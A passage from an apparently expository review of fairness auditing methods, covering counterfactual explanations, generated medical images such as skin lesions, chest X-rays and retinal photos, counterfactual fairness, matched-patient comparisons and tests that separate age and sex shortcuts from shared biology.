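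In one example, a lender refuses a woman a loan, and five counterfactuals would each reverse the decision. The one that changes the fewest inputs changes her income and gender. A lender who wants to avoid mentioning gender can instead choose the counterfactual with the smallest distance based on scaled values. Both criteria are standard, so the switch would not look wrong. The best counterfactual then changes her income, job contract and age, at a distance of 1.025, compared with 1.044 for the one that changes gender.

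Hinns and colleagues found that auditors could rarely detect such selection, even with full access to the procedure that generated the explanations. Legitimate choices of method and settings often changed the quality of the explanations more than cherry-picking did. Hinns and colleagues recommend setting the procedure in advance and making it reproducible. More simply, an auditor who can run the model can list every counterfactual that changes one or two inputs, rather than rely on the provider's choice. For the extra-care score, the list would show both the visit and the condition.

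### From one patient to a group

Wachter and colleagues thought large-scale statistical analysis was a more promising way to find systematic bias than explanations of individual decisions. Later methods combine the two by collecting counterfactuals for many people.

In *PreCoF*, Goethals, Martens and Calders (2024) count how often each input changes in each group's explanations. If sex is an input and changing it alone reverses decisions, the bias is explicit. To find implicit bias, they look for other inputs that appear more often in the protected group's explanations. In the hospital example, "more visits" might appear more often for patients who live far from a clinic.

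How the search works determines whether the count of explanations that mention an input differs between groups. If the score adds up its inputs, the same input will need the smallest scaled change for every patient, apart from complications such as inputs that must be whole numbers. "More visits" could then appear in every explanation in both groups, and the count would show no difference. The size of the change would still be informative. *On Explaining Unfairness* describes measures of burden, which compare how far people in each group are from a favourable decision. An auditor could take refused patients who have four conditions and check whether those in one group need more extra visits than those in the other.

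*Counterfactual Fair Opportunity* (2023) looks for proxies using a second model that predicts the protected characteristic from the other inputs. For each refused person, the method generates counterfactuals that would be accepted and checks whether the second model now assigns the person to a different group. It then correlates the changes in each input with these changes in predicted group. If adding visits both secures care for a patient and leads the second model to place them in the better-served group, visits are probably a proxy. The method thus links an input's effect on the decision to its association with the protected characteristic, which a single counterfactual does not do, but it requires group labels to train the second model.

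### Generating an altered image

On images, the basic search usually finds tiny changes to many pixels that reverse the network's prediction but that a person can't see, so they are useless as explanations. Wachter and colleagues note that the altered images seem to lie just outside the range of real images. Researchers therefore usually train a second network, called a generator, to produce changes that look realistic.

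Progressive exaggeration trains the generator against a discriminator, a network that tries to tell generated images from real ones. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, used a version that works as follows:

1. Divide the classifier's output, from 0 to 1, into ten equal bands.
2. Give the generator an image and a target band, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and have it produce an altered image.
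3. Penalise the generator if the discriminator recognises the image as generated, or if the classifier's output misses the target.
4. Feed the altered image back in, with the original band as the target, and penalise the generator if it fails to recover the original. This discourages unnecessary changes.

The classifier stays fixed throughout. The trained generator can turn one photograph of a mole into a "benign" and a "malignant" version, and the differences between them suggest which features the classifier uses.

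Latent shift, the technique behind Gifsplanation, needs less training. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short code, z, and rebuilds the image from it. The auditor calculates how the classifier's score f would change as each number in the code changes, moves the code in that direction, and rebuilds the image:

z′ = z + λ × ∂f(D(z))/∂z

Here D is the part of the autoencoder that rebuilds the image, and λ sets the size of the change. A series of values for λ gives a short animation in which the supposed signs of disease grow or fade. The autoencoder does not depend on the classifier, so an auditor can reuse it with another classifier.

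Both techniques may alter several features at once. StylEx, a method from Google, tries to separate these features. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang and Cole-Lewis, 2024) describes how StylEx trains a generator to reproduce each image closely enough that the classifier's output stays the same. It then varies the generator's internal settings one at a time and keeps those that most affect the classifier's output. A panel of clinicians, social scientists and other experts views the resulting animations and discusses what each one shows.

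### What StylEx found

The Google team applied StylEx to eight prediction tasks using external eye photographs, retinal photographs and chest X-rays. Some tasks had known visual signs, so the team could check StylEx's explanations against them. For cataract, StylEx produced the spoke-like opacities that doctors look for.

In another result, a network estimated haemoglobin, the oxygen-carrying protein in blood, from photographs of the eye. Thicker eyeliner, a cue few auditors would have thought to test, lowered the estimate. Women wear more eye make-up than men and tend to have lower haemoglobin, so the network had probably learned to use eyeliner as a sign of sex.

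StylEx also produced a partial explanation of how networks predict race from chest X-rays. One influential feature was the apparent height of the collarbones, which differs between X-rays of standing outpatients and those of patients in hospital beds. The racial mix of the two kinds of X-ray also differed, in the direction that would explain the result. Some of the racial information may therefore come from how staff took the image, but probably not all of it, because networks could still predict race after many attempts to remove that information.

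Lang and Cole-Lewis describe these findings as hypotheses that do not establish causes. The team checked the collarbone result against the records, so it has better support than a picture alone would provide.

Sometimes the altered image reveals a shortcut without any further records. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that classified portraits by hair colour and had seen few blond men in training. When the method altered portraits of blond women until the network classified them as "not blond", it sometimes produced blond men. The hair was visibly still blond, so the network must have been using gender. Bender and colleagues give such images their correct label and add them to the training data to weaken the shortcut.

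### A method without a generator

A generator is itself a complex model, so an odd feature in an altered image could come from the generator or from the classifier. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, avoid this problem by borrowing pixel values from real images. To alter a brain scan that the classifier calls healthy, their method proceeds as follows:

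1. Find the most similar scan that the classifier calls diseased.
2. Look up the smallest set of pixels that is enough, with everything else masked, for the classifier to call that scan diseased. The researchers calculate these sets in advance by masking different parts of each scan.
3. Place a small rectangle at the corresponding position in the healthy scan.
4. Move the pixels in the rectangle step by step towards the values in that set, and run the classifier after each step.
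5. If the prediction does not change, try a larger rectangle. If it does, smooth the edges and stop.

The team tested this on 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions that classifiers had called negative. With a strict limit on how different the altered image could look, the method reversed 85% of the predictions for brain scans and 67% of those for skin lesions. Two generator-based methods reversed fewer of both. One of the generators turned very different patients into almost identical images, so its images reveal little about why the classifier reached its decision in any one case.

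The altered images need not look like real disease. Kelly and colleagues consider this acceptable in an audit, because auditors are looking for small, medically meaningless changes that reverse a diagnosis. But the method has not yet been tested with clinicians or on cues such as sex or skin tone. It also searches for a small local change, so it is poorly suited to finding a cue spread over the whole image.

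### An audit of five skin-cancer classifiers

DeGrave and colleagues used generated images for a much larger audit, which they first released as a preprint in May 2023. They examined five systems for telling melanoma, the deadliest common skin cancer, from harmless lesions that resemble it:

- DeepDerm, a reproduction of a well-known academic classifier.
- ModelDerm, an academic classifier with a later version approved for use in Europe.
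- Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, two smartphone apps.
- SIIM-ISIC, a smaller version of the winning entry in a 2020 competition.

They used one collection of 20,260 dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying device that shows deeper layers of skin, and another of 889 ordinary clinical photographs. The team built a separate generator for each combination of system and collection, ten in all, and each took between a week and a month to train.

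For each original image, the generator produced a benign and a malignant version. The researchers kept an original only if, for all five systems, the classifier's decision differed between the two versions and neither dermatologist saw obvious flaws. This left 100 dermoscopic images and 92 clinical photographs, or about 960 pairs across the systems.

Two dermatologists examined the pairs independently, without knowing which system a pair came from or which version the system classified as malignant. For each pair, they judged which version looked more like melanoma and recorded every difference they noticed. Each dermatologist described the differences in their own words for the first 100 pairs. The team then grouped these descriptions into a standard list, which the dermatologists could still add to. They gave thousands of responses in total.

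| Difference between versions | Usual effect on the prediction |
|---|---|
| Darker lesion | More malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images |
| More colours in the lesion | More malignant |
| Darker background skin | More malignant |
| Pinker background skin | More benign for DeepDerm, more malignant for Scanoma |
| More hair on the background skin | More benign in dermoscopic images, sometimes more malignant in clinical photographs |
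| More prominent skin grooves | More benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm |

The darkness of the lesion was the most frequent difference for every system, appearing in most pairs, except when ModelDerm was given dermoscopic images, a type it had never been trained on. Dermatologists also treat dark pigment as a warning sign, so this result is reassuring. The researchers found no dermatological literature establishing the background features in the table as common diagnostic signs.

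Darker background skin was the second most frequent difference in clinical photographs, and it was consistently associated with malignant predictions. This difference was most prominent for SIIM-ISIC, which was trained only on images of light skin. If these systems use dark skin itself as a sign of cancer, they could produce more false positives for patients with darker skin.

The audit does not establish that the classifiers respond to skin tone. In the counterfactual images, the darker area was sometimes only a rim around the lesion, which made the lesion look larger, or a patch already in shadow. Even when the whole background darkened, the cause could have been skin tone, lighting or camera settings, which the generators could not separate. DeGrave and colleagues argue that a response to lighting would also be worrying, because camera makers have often designed their products to reproduce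 light skin better than dark skin. Separating these explanations would require an attribute counterfactual that changed only skin tone.

The evidence for pinker skin is stronger because the team could test it directly. They shifted the colours of all 20,260 dermoscopic images by a fixed amount, without a generator, and ran each system again. DeepDerm gave the pinker images more benign predictions and Scanoma gave them more malignant ones, as the dermatologists' responses had suggested. The tint usually covered the whole image evenly, which points to lighting or colour balance. Two photographs of the same mole under different lamps could therefore get different scores.

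*Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023), the published version, likewise reports that the classifiers relied on both the pigment patterns dermatologists use and undesirable features such as colour balance.

### Why a heat map would probably miss these cues

DeGrave and colleagues also tried Expected Gradients, KernelSHAP and Grad-CAM on the SIIM-ISIC system. The heat maps showed only that the system might be using the lesion. A lesion's darkness, number of colours and pigment pattern all occupy the same pixels, so a bright patch there could represent any of them.

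A tint covers every pixel, so it would barely stand out on a map, like other faint, widespread cues. Even if a map coloured the background brightly, it would not show whether the cue was pinkness, darkness or texture.

Bender and colleagues note that attribution methods, including heat maps, cannot highlight the absence of a feature. In the dermatology audit, Scanoma misclassified one harmless lesion as a melanoma partly because the surrounding skin lacked prominent grooves. ModelDerm missed a melanoma, and the counterfactual version it classified as malignant had lighter pigment, redder skin and less hair. A counterfactual can add the missing grooves or redness, showing what would have changed the prediction.

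### Several changes at once

The main weakness of these images is that several features can change together. Three changed in the ModelDerm example, so the pair does not show how much each contributed or whether any one would have been enough. StylEx varies one setting at a time, but a single setting can also change more than one visible feature.

Rahman and colleagues measured this problem in the generator they built for auditing melanoma classifiers, which had a separate control for each of seven features. They turned up the control for pigmentation and used another network, trained on experts' labels, to measure what had changed. The reading for pigmentation rose by 3.2 standard deviations, but that for a blue-white veil, another sign of melanoma, rose by 7.2. A classifier that responded to this control might have been responding mainly to the veil.

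Generators can also favour particular changes for reasons unrelated to the classifier. Before Rahman and colleagues corrected their generator, about 80% of its typical images had an average colour outside the range that covers 99% of real images. An auditor looking for a colour bias could easily attribute such a shift to the classifier. DeGrave and colleagues reduced this risk by comparing two generated versions of an image with each other rather than with the original, because a shift that affects both versions equally cancels out.

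They also corrected a subtler fault in the original progressive exaggeration method. Its discriminator compared each generated image with real images that received the same prediction, which encouraged the generator to copy anything those images had in common, whether or not the classifier used it. To demonstrate this, the team trained a classifier on images without added marks, then put a red dot on every melanoma in the generator's training data. The original method changed the dot, unlike the corrected one, and so would have misled an auditor into thinking the classifier relied on it.

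Realistic images do not prevent such errors. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* reports that eye specialists could hardly tell generated retinal images from real ones, but the red dot would have looked equally convincing whether or not the classifier used it.

The results also depend on the auditor's choices. DeGrave and colleagues reduced one penalty, for failing to recover the original image, from 100 to 3 because the stronger penalty made the changes too slight to see, though a classifier might still respond to them. The dermatologists could record only what they noticed and could put into words, so the method might miss a pattern that a network uses but medicine has no name for. This is a serious limitation when checking whether X-ray models rely on race, because radiologists cannot see the cue.

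The number of pairs in which a feature changes does not measure how strongly it affects predictions. A feature may change often because it is relevant to many images, because the generator changes it easily or because dermatologists notice it readily. The dermatologists recorded a difference in pinkness most often for SIIM-ISIC, in 42% of its dermoscopic pairs. But when the researchers recoloured the images directly, DeepDerm's output changed most, falling by 0.17.

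## Does the prediction change when only the patient's sex, age or race changes?

A search for counterfactual explanations starts with a different prediction and looks for any change to the input that would produce it. An auditor who suspects that a model relies on sex can instead change the patient's sex and see whether the prediction changes. Deciding what else should change along with sex complicates the test.

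### The flip test and its blind spot

In the simplest version, the flip test, the auditor changes only the entry for sex or race in each record and runs the model again. If any score changes, the model uses that entry directly. The researchers who built the UCLA Alzheimer's model did this test with recorded race and ethnicity.

The test cannot detect proxies. In the model f = Z, flipping group membership (A) changes no score. But if deprivation (Z) is allowed to follow A, changing everyone from A = 0 to A = 1 raises the average score from 0.2 to 0.8. (This assumes that belonging to the group accounts for the whole difference in deprivation.)

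The flip test can also raise a false alarm. Suppose a device reads two points too high in the protected group, and a model corrects for this by subtracting two points when A = 1. A patient in this group with a true value of 90 gets a reading of 92, which the model corrects to 90. If the auditor flips A but keeps the reading at 92, the model uses 92 instead of 90 and the score changes. The model appears to treat the groups differently, although its correction makes it treat patients with the same true value alike. The score would have stayed the same if the auditor had also changed the reading to 90, which is what the device would show for the same patient outside the protected group.

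### Counterfactual fairness

To let other inputs follow the protected characteristic, the auditor needs a causal diagram, which shows with arrows what affects what. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, built a definition of fairness on such diagrams. A prediction is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group, with everything that group membership affects changing accordingly. Write Ŷ for the prediction, X for the other inputs and U for background factors that nothing in the diagram causes. The definition requires that, for every possible prediction y and every other group a′,

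P( Ŷ with A set to a = y | X = x, A = a ) = P( Ŷ with A set to a′ = y | X = x, A = a )

The model f = Z can illustrate the calculation's three steps. Each patient has a background number U, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Patients in the protected group live in a deprived area if U is below 0.8, and other patients do if U is below 0.2.

1. Infer the background factors from the record. If a patient has A = 1 and Z = 1, U must be below 0.8.
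2. Set A to 0 and leave U alone.
3. Recalculate the rest. Z is now 1 only if U is below 0.2, which has a probability of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25.

The patient's actual score is 1, but the expected counterfactual score is 0.25, so the model is not counterfactually fair. A model is always counterfactually fair if it uses only inputs that the protected characteristic does not affect, directly or indirectly.

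The answer for an individual depends on assumptions that we can't test with any data. Suppose instead that each patient has two unrelated background numbers, one that determines deprivation if they belong to the protected group and one that determines it if they don't. This account fits the same records equally well, but for a patient with A = 1 and Z = 0 it gives an expected counterfactual score of 0.2, while the first account gives 0.

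Changing a patient's sex or age may also change whether they would have become ill. Pfohl, Duan and colleagues therefore required equal predictions only when the real patient and the counterfactual one have the same outcome (*Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction*, 2019). They applied this to models that predict death in hospital and long stays. They generated the counterfactual records with a neural network, which relied on the assumption that group membership and unrecorded factors together produce both the record and the outcome. They acknowledge that hospital records alone generally cannot show whether a model meets their criterion.

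### Does "the same patient with a different race" mean anything?

Some philosophers and legal scholars object to the question itself. Anyone who draws a causal diagram assumes that each arrow is a separate mechanism that could be changed without affecting the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* that this assumption is false for sex and race. In a causal diagram, sex is represented as a bodily trait that causes social differences. In their view, many of those differences are part of what it means to be a woman or a man in a given society, so one cannot remove them and still have the same category.

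In the 1970s, Berkeley accepted 44% of male applicants to its graduate programmes and 35% of female ones. The gap vanished within departments, because women applied more often to the competitive ones. The usual causal diagram has one arrow from sex to admission and another path through the choice of department, and people who use it count only the direct arrow as discrimination. That distinction makes sense only if sex and the choice of department are separable. A clinical auditor faces the same difficulty with race and neighbourhood in a segregated city.

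Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, adds that calling something discrimination is partly a moral judgement, which no counterfactual comparison can supply. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) reviews work on social categories and concludes that most may not allow the kind of change these tests require.

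One reply is that the tests change a signal of race, not race itself. For example, a researcher can change the name an employer sees on an application. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, argues that such tests are compatible with the view that race is a social construct, although deciding what counts as a signal of race takes sociological and moral judgement. *Is Race a Cause?* (2022) defends the causal language more directly, arguing that nobody can explain racial discrimination without treating race as a cause. *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters* argues that tests based on perceived race are possible but still depend on theories of what race is and what counts as fair treatment, which researchers rarely state.

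The reply that an audit changes only the signal of a trait, not the trait itself, seems strong for software, because a model receives only a column or a set of pixels and the auditor knows exactly what changed. The objection still matters when the auditor decides whether to change neighbourhood along with race, because the auditor cannot settle that by inspecting the model's code.

### Matching real patients

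An auditor can compare real patients who are clinically similar but belong to different groups, which avoids the need to invent patients. Xu, Hwang and colleagues built a tool for this called EquiLense (*Integrating Group and Individual Fairness Auditing in Clinical AI*, 2025). They tested it on models that predict delirium and readmission after surgery, using the records of 59,047 patients aged 50 or over.

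EquiLense compares patients on clinical inputs such as age, body mass index, other illnesses and type of surgery. It leaves out sex, race and insurance type. Two patients match if their cosine distance, a measure of how much the pattern of values differs between two records, is at most 0.01. The tool then calculates the mean predicted probability difference, or MPPD:

MPPD = (1/m) Σ | f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ) |

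where the sum runs over the m matched pairs between two groups.

For the delirium model, which had an AUC of 0.78, the MPPD was 0.119 between white and Asian patients and 0.074 among white patients. The second figure is the baseline, because even similar patients of the same race get somewhat different scores. The gap between the two figures, 0.045, was the largest for any group compared with white patients. When Xu and colleagues retrained the model without race and ethnicity, the differences shrank for most pairs of groups and the AUC barely changed. This suggests that the model had been using race directly, which a flip test could also have detected.

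The MPPD ignores the sign of each difference. It is 0.1 whether a model scores Asian patients 0.1 higher than white patients in every pair, or 0.1 higher in half the pairs and 0.1 lower in the other half. The published figures therefore do not show whether the model overestimated or underestimated the risk for Asian patients relative to white patients. An auditor could find out by averaging the signed differences.

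Matching can detect a proxy only if patients are not matched on it. If EquiLense matched patients on deprivation, the model f = Z would give both members of every pair the same score, and the MPPD would be zero. If it left deprivation out, and deprivation were unrelated to the matching variables, the MPPD would be 0.68 between the groups and 0.32 within each group. Xu and colleagues note that even body mass index and recorded illnesses may reflect unequal access to care, so clinical matching can hide some of the bias an auditor is looking for.

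They describe the MPPD as a screening measure, because a high value could also reflect poor matching or a medically appropriate difference. The test data included only 32 Native American patients, too few for a reliable comparison.

### Changing one attribute of an image

Sex isn't a separate input in an X-ray, so the auditor needs a generator that can redraw a scan as if the patient's sex were different. A causal generator treats a scan as the result of some listed attributes and u, which stands for everything else about the patient. It follows the same three steps as counterfactual fairness. It infers u from the scan and its attributes, changes one attribute, and redraws the scan with the same u. In a toy example with a one-pixel scan, brightness is u for a man and u + 3 for a woman. If a woman's pixel has a brightness of 10, u is 7, so the male version has a brightness of 7.

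*High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023) generated counterfactual versions of real chest X-rays, with age, sex, race and disease as the attributes. Its causal diagram included an assumed effect of age on the risk of pleural effusion.

Here too, an auditor has to decide what else should change. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas, 2026) distinguishes three approaches. A diagram from *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) can illustrate them. In it, age affects the risk of effusion, and effusion affects the camera view, because patients who cannot stand are X-rayed lying down. Suppose an auditor adds effusion to a scan.

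- The deterministic approach changes only the effusion, like a flip test.
- The undirected approach also updates whatever is correlated with effusion, so the patient may become older.
- The causal approach follows the arrows, so the view may change but the patient's age does not.

### The camera-view experiment

Xing and colleagues tested whether generated images can reveal a shortcut of known strength. The shortcut was the camera view, which was either PA (the beam passes from back to front, usually with the patient standing) or AP (the beam passes from front to back). They selected X-rays from the NIH collection so that the probability that a patient with effusion had a PA view ranged from 0.50 to 0.95, in ten steps. At the lowest setting, 17.9% of PA images and 9.9% of AP images showed effusion. At the highest, the figures were 81.0% and 0.6%.

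They trained classifiers to detect effusion at each setting and used a generator to switch the view in every test image. The share of predictions that changed rose from 11% at the lowest setting to 47% at the highest. As a control, they mirrored, shifted or recoloured the original images without changing the view, and the share of changed predictions stayed flat. The AUC on real images was between 0.72 and 0.84 throughout, so a hospital that checked only accuracy on similarly skewed data could have missed the problem.

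The rise is good evidence that the test responds to the shortcut, because the researchers used the same generator at every setting. A single figure would be much harder to interpret, because the control images had not passed through the generator and so cannot rule out a reaction to its side effects. When a closely related version of the generator changed the view, a separate classifier found that effusion status stayed the same in only 73% of images. Some predictions may have changed because the apparent disease did.

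Camera view is also easier to change in an image than sex or race. It is clearly defined, and the generator changed it successfully in more than 99% of images.

### Averaging over many versions of a patient

A model might respond to sex only in older patients, which a single altered image could miss. *Counterfactual Marginalisation* (Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues, 2026) therefore generates 16 versions of each chest X-ray, covering both sexes at eight ages from 20 to 90. It averages the model's 16 predictions into a "marginalised" prediction and calculates several measures from the set.

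In a smaller example with four versions, the patient is a 70-year-old man with effusion and the hospital acts on scores above 0.5.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Woman, 40 | 0.3 |
| Man, 40 | 0.6 |
| Woman, 70 | 0.4 |
| Man, 70 (actual) | 0.9 |

- The marginalised prediction is 0.55.
- The variance of the scores, which measures instability, is 0.0525.
- The flip rate is 0.5, because two of the four versions fall on the other side of the threshold.
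- The marginal risk is the error of the average prediction. With the usual logarithmic penalty, it is −ln 0.55, or 0.60.
- The expected risk is the average error of the four predictions, 0.68.
- The worst-case risk is the largest of the four errors, 1.20.

Other measures show whether the marginalised predictions match actual disease rates, and whether averaging changes the decision for a patient or the ranking of patients.

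The researchers tested the measures on models with known biases. In one test, they raised an ordinary model's scores for women by three increasing amounts. The standard error on real images barely changed after the first two increases, from 0.444 to 0.445 and 0.443, then rose to 0.502 after the third. The expected risk rose every time, from 0.594 to 0.724, 0.771 and 0.919. They also trained models on data that linked effusion to sex or age. Across nine increases in bias, covering all three kinds of biased model, the expected risk rose in an average of 8.66 of them and the standard error in 6.33.

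The variance and flip rate don't require diagnoses, so a hospital could calculate them before it knows who is ill. Both were strongly correlated with the gaps in AUC between groups. But in a test on X-rays from another hospital, the flip rate was 14.3% for the ordinary model and 15.8% for the model with the strongest sex bias. An auditor who had only one of these models could not tell from its flip rate which one it was. The 14.3% might come from the ordinary model's use of age and sex, or from flaws in the generated images.

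### Synthetic patients for small groups

Fairness audits often have too few patients in the groups that matter most. An auditor can help correct this by altering images to show every patient as a member of the small group. If 50 of 1,000 patients belong to the group, its average score would then be based on 1,000 images instead of 50. This reduces random error but not any systematic error in the generator.

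Another approach is to generate images of new patients. In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) trained a generator to produce chest CT images for a given age, sex and COVID-19 status. They then tested five COVID-19 classifiers on 71,037 synthetic images, on 16,761 real images, and on a larger set of 71,037 real images that served as the reference.

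They ranked seven age and sex groups by how well the classifiers performed on them. The ranking from the synthetic set matched the reference exactly, with a correlation of 1.00, while the ranking from the small real set reached only 0.61. Whether the synthetic or the real set better estimated the size of the differences depended on how many real images a group had. The table shows the average error in the Matthews correlation coefficient, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

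| Real images of the group in the small test set | Error, synthetic set | Error, small real set |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,500 | 0.081 | 0.183 |
| 1,500 or more | 0.178 | 0.070 |

Synthetic patients might therefore show which small groups need attention, but real patients are better once there are enough of them. The comparison probably makes the synthetic set look better than it would in practice, because about 72% of the images in the pool used for both real test sets had also been used to train the generator. A hospital with only a small test set would not have such data. The generator also had little control over age. A separate classifier recovered the intended age group in only 33 to 37% of the synthetic images, compared with 20% for guessing. The study covered one generator and one dataset.

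### When the generator changes the disease too

The main threat to all these image tests is that the generator learns from the same kind of biased data as the model. If most men in its training data have effusion and most women do not, it may add fluid when it edits a woman's image to look like a man's. A model that relies only on fluid would then change its prediction, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the model uses sex. If a model instead gives men lower scores than equally ill women, the added fluid could offset the drop and hide the bias.

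Methods that edit one feature of a chest X-ray can also change others. *An Interpretable Local Editing Model for Counterfactual Medical Image Generation* (2026) shows four existing methods adding oedema to an X-ray. Three also altered the patient's apparent race, and the fourth substantially changed the apparent age. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) reports similar unwanted shifts in race and sex when a common technique changed the finding in an X-ray, and proposes a way to suppress them. Xing and colleagues compared four generators and found that effusion status stayed the same in 67 to 89% of images after a change of sex. These figures are uncertain because the classifier used to judge effusion status makes mistakes.

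An auditor can check a generator in several ways before trusting a result:

- Redraw each image without changing any attribute. The image and the model's prediction should stay the same.
- Change the patient's sex and then change it back. The result should match the original.
- Use separate classifiers to confirm that sex has changed and that disease, age and camera view have not.
- Compare the generated images with real ones to see whether they look realistic as a set.
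- Repeat the assessment with other classifiers. Xing and colleagues had six outside classifiers judge the same attempts to add or remove effusion, and the estimated success rate ranged from 32 to 47%. Their own classifier had put it at 66%. The six largely agreed, however, on which generators were better.
- Ask people to look. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026), annotators checked altered portraits to see whether the person's sex had changed and features such as hair colour had not. Radiologists could check an X-ray for disease in the same way, but not for race.
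- Use different generators for training and auditing. Xing and colleagues reduced their classifiers' reliance on camera view by adding view-switched images to the training data. They audited the result with a differently trained version of the generator, so that a classifier could not pass merely by learning the first one's habits.

None of these checks can rule out an unrecorded common cause. If one hospital treats sicker patients and more men, and the records do not name the hospital, a generator may learn the hospital's image style as part of how men's scans look. Xing and colleagues also tested whether u, the part of the scan that should stay fixed, still contained information about the listed attributes. In their best version, a simple classifier predicted the patient's original sex from u with an AUC of 0.76.

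## When is a model's use of age, sex or race a bias?

Glaucoma damages the optic nerve and becomes far more common with age. Ageing and glaucoma both change the optic disc. If a model gets worse at detecting glaucoma once an auditor removes information about age, there are two possible reasons. One is what Sharma calls a shortcut, where the model treats older-looking eyes as diseased and will therefore flag healthy older patients. The other is what Sharma calls an overlap, where glaucoma makes an eye look older, so removing the signs of age also removes some signs of the disease.

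### Separating a shortcut from shared biology

Age works as a shortcut only if it helps predict who is ill. Among patients of the same age it predicts nothing, but an overlap is still there in the image. Sharma's test, from November 2026, uses this difference:

1. Run the images through a network whose weights stay fixed, and record each image's features, x. Train a simple disease classifier on the features and measure its AUC.
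2. Find the direction in which the features change with age by subtracting the average features of patients under 60 from those of patients aged 60 or over. Find the direction for sex in the same way.
3. Remove both directions from every image's features, retrain the classifier and measure the change in AUC. If u₁ and u₂ are the two directions, adjusted to have length 1 and to be at right angles, then

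   x̃ = x − (x·u₁)u₁ − (x·u₂)u₂

   Δ = AUC after removal − AUC before removal

4. Pair each diseased patient with a healthy patient of the same sex whose age is within two years. Repeat the first three steps on these pairs alone to get the matched change, Δₘ.
5. Give each patient the age and sex of another, randomly chosen patient, and repeat the removal on the same pairs. Do this 20 times. Removing any two directions can cost some accuracy, and this control measures how much. The excess is

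   E = Δₘ − average Δₘ with shuffled ages and sexes

6. Repeat the matching 20 times, because a single set of pairs could be lucky.

For example, suppose an image has the features (2, 1) and the age direction is (0.6, 0.8). The image's position along that direction is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Removing the age component by subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component in the age direction.

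An E close to zero indicates a shortcut and a negative E indicates an overlap. Sharma reports an overlap only if E is negative in at least 18 of the 20 matchings and averages at least 0.001 in size.

### What the test found

Sharma applied the test to three networks on each of two sets of retinal photographs, and to three networks on chest X-rays for each of two conditions, an enlarged heart and pleural effusion. Removing age and sex lowered the AUC in all 12 cases. The largest losses were for glaucoma on PAPILA, a set of 420 eyes from 210 patients in which the healthy people were younger than those with glaucoma. PAPILA yielded only 79 pairs, too few to match on sex as well as age.

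| Network | Change in AUC, all eyes | Change in AUC, matched eyes | Average E | Matchings with negative E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RETFound | −0.057 | +0.010 | +0.017 | 1 of 20 |
| DINOv2 | −0.090 | −0.003 | +0.003 | 8 of 20 |
| Dual-IFM | −0.032 | +0.012 | +0.010 | 1 of 20 |

For DINOv2, removing the real directions from the matched eyes reduced performance by 0.003, while removing shuffled ones reduced it by about 0.006, so E is positive. The loss of 0.090 had disappeared. The classifiers still reached an AUC of 0.72 to 0.80 on the matched eyes, so they had also learned real signs of glaucoma.

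A small comparison of healthy PAPILA eyes supports the shortcut interpretation. The ten eyes that RETFound scored highest for glaucoma came from people 15 years older than those with the ten lowest-scoring eyes. Yet the two groups had similar cup-to-disc ratios, the measurement doctors use to assess glaucoma.

Matching on age alone can give the wrong answer. For an enlarged heart, a small excess loss remained in at least 18 of the 20 age matchings for every network, which looked like an overlap. This excess disappeared when Sharma also matched on sex, so the networks had been using sex as a shortcut. In the end, none of the 12 cases showed an overlap.

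### Checks with known answers

When a test finds no overlap, the result is informative only if the test can detect one. Sharma planted overlaps by shifting the features of diseased patients in the age direction, as if the disease made every patient look older. On chest X-rays, the test detected shifts of both a quarter and a half of a standard deviation, which gave excesses of −0.010 and −0.024. Sharma also picked younger healthy controls to widen the age gap between patients with and without glaucoma from 5.3 to 9.3 years. RETFound's loss on all patients nearly doubled, from 0.030 to 0.058, but its excess on matched patients barely changed, as expected if matching removes the effect of the age gap.

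The test is much less sensitive than the original losses suggest. On retinal photographs, the larger planted overlap raised the loss on all patients from 0.022 to 0.125 but produced an excess of only −0.007, because the classifier recovered most of the missing information from other features. That experiment had 316 diseased eyes to match, four times the number of pairs in PAPILA. The test could therefore have missed a real overlap in PAPILA.

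The test can also report an overlap where none exists. It did so in three of six attempts with DINOv2 when Sharma planted a pure age shortcut, with excesses of up to 0.005. Sharma therefore treats 0.005 as the smallest excess the test can resolve.

The removal is also only linear. Afterwards, a linear classifier could no longer tell which patients were 60 or over, but a small neural network could still do so from RETFound's features almost as well as before (an AUC of 0.715, down from 0.722). A more complex disease classifier could therefore still use age. Matching on age and sex also does not control for the hospital or the camera.

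### When age is a real risk factor

A shortcut in Sharma's sense is not always a mistake. If a disease is more common in older people, a model can make better predictions by taking age into account, as a doctor would. Using age would still count as a shortcut under the matched test, because the benefit disappears among patients of the same age.

Removing age and sex lowered the networks' performance on cataract by about 0.01 on all patients and essentially not at all on matched ones. Sharma describes cataract as an age-related disease without a shortcut, since the networks detected it almost perfectly in matched patients. But the pattern of losses is the same as for glaucoma, only smaller. Such a loss reveals a fault if the link between age and disease will not hold where a hospital uses the model. In PAPILA the link came partly from which healthy people were in the dataset, so a hospital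 should not rely on it.

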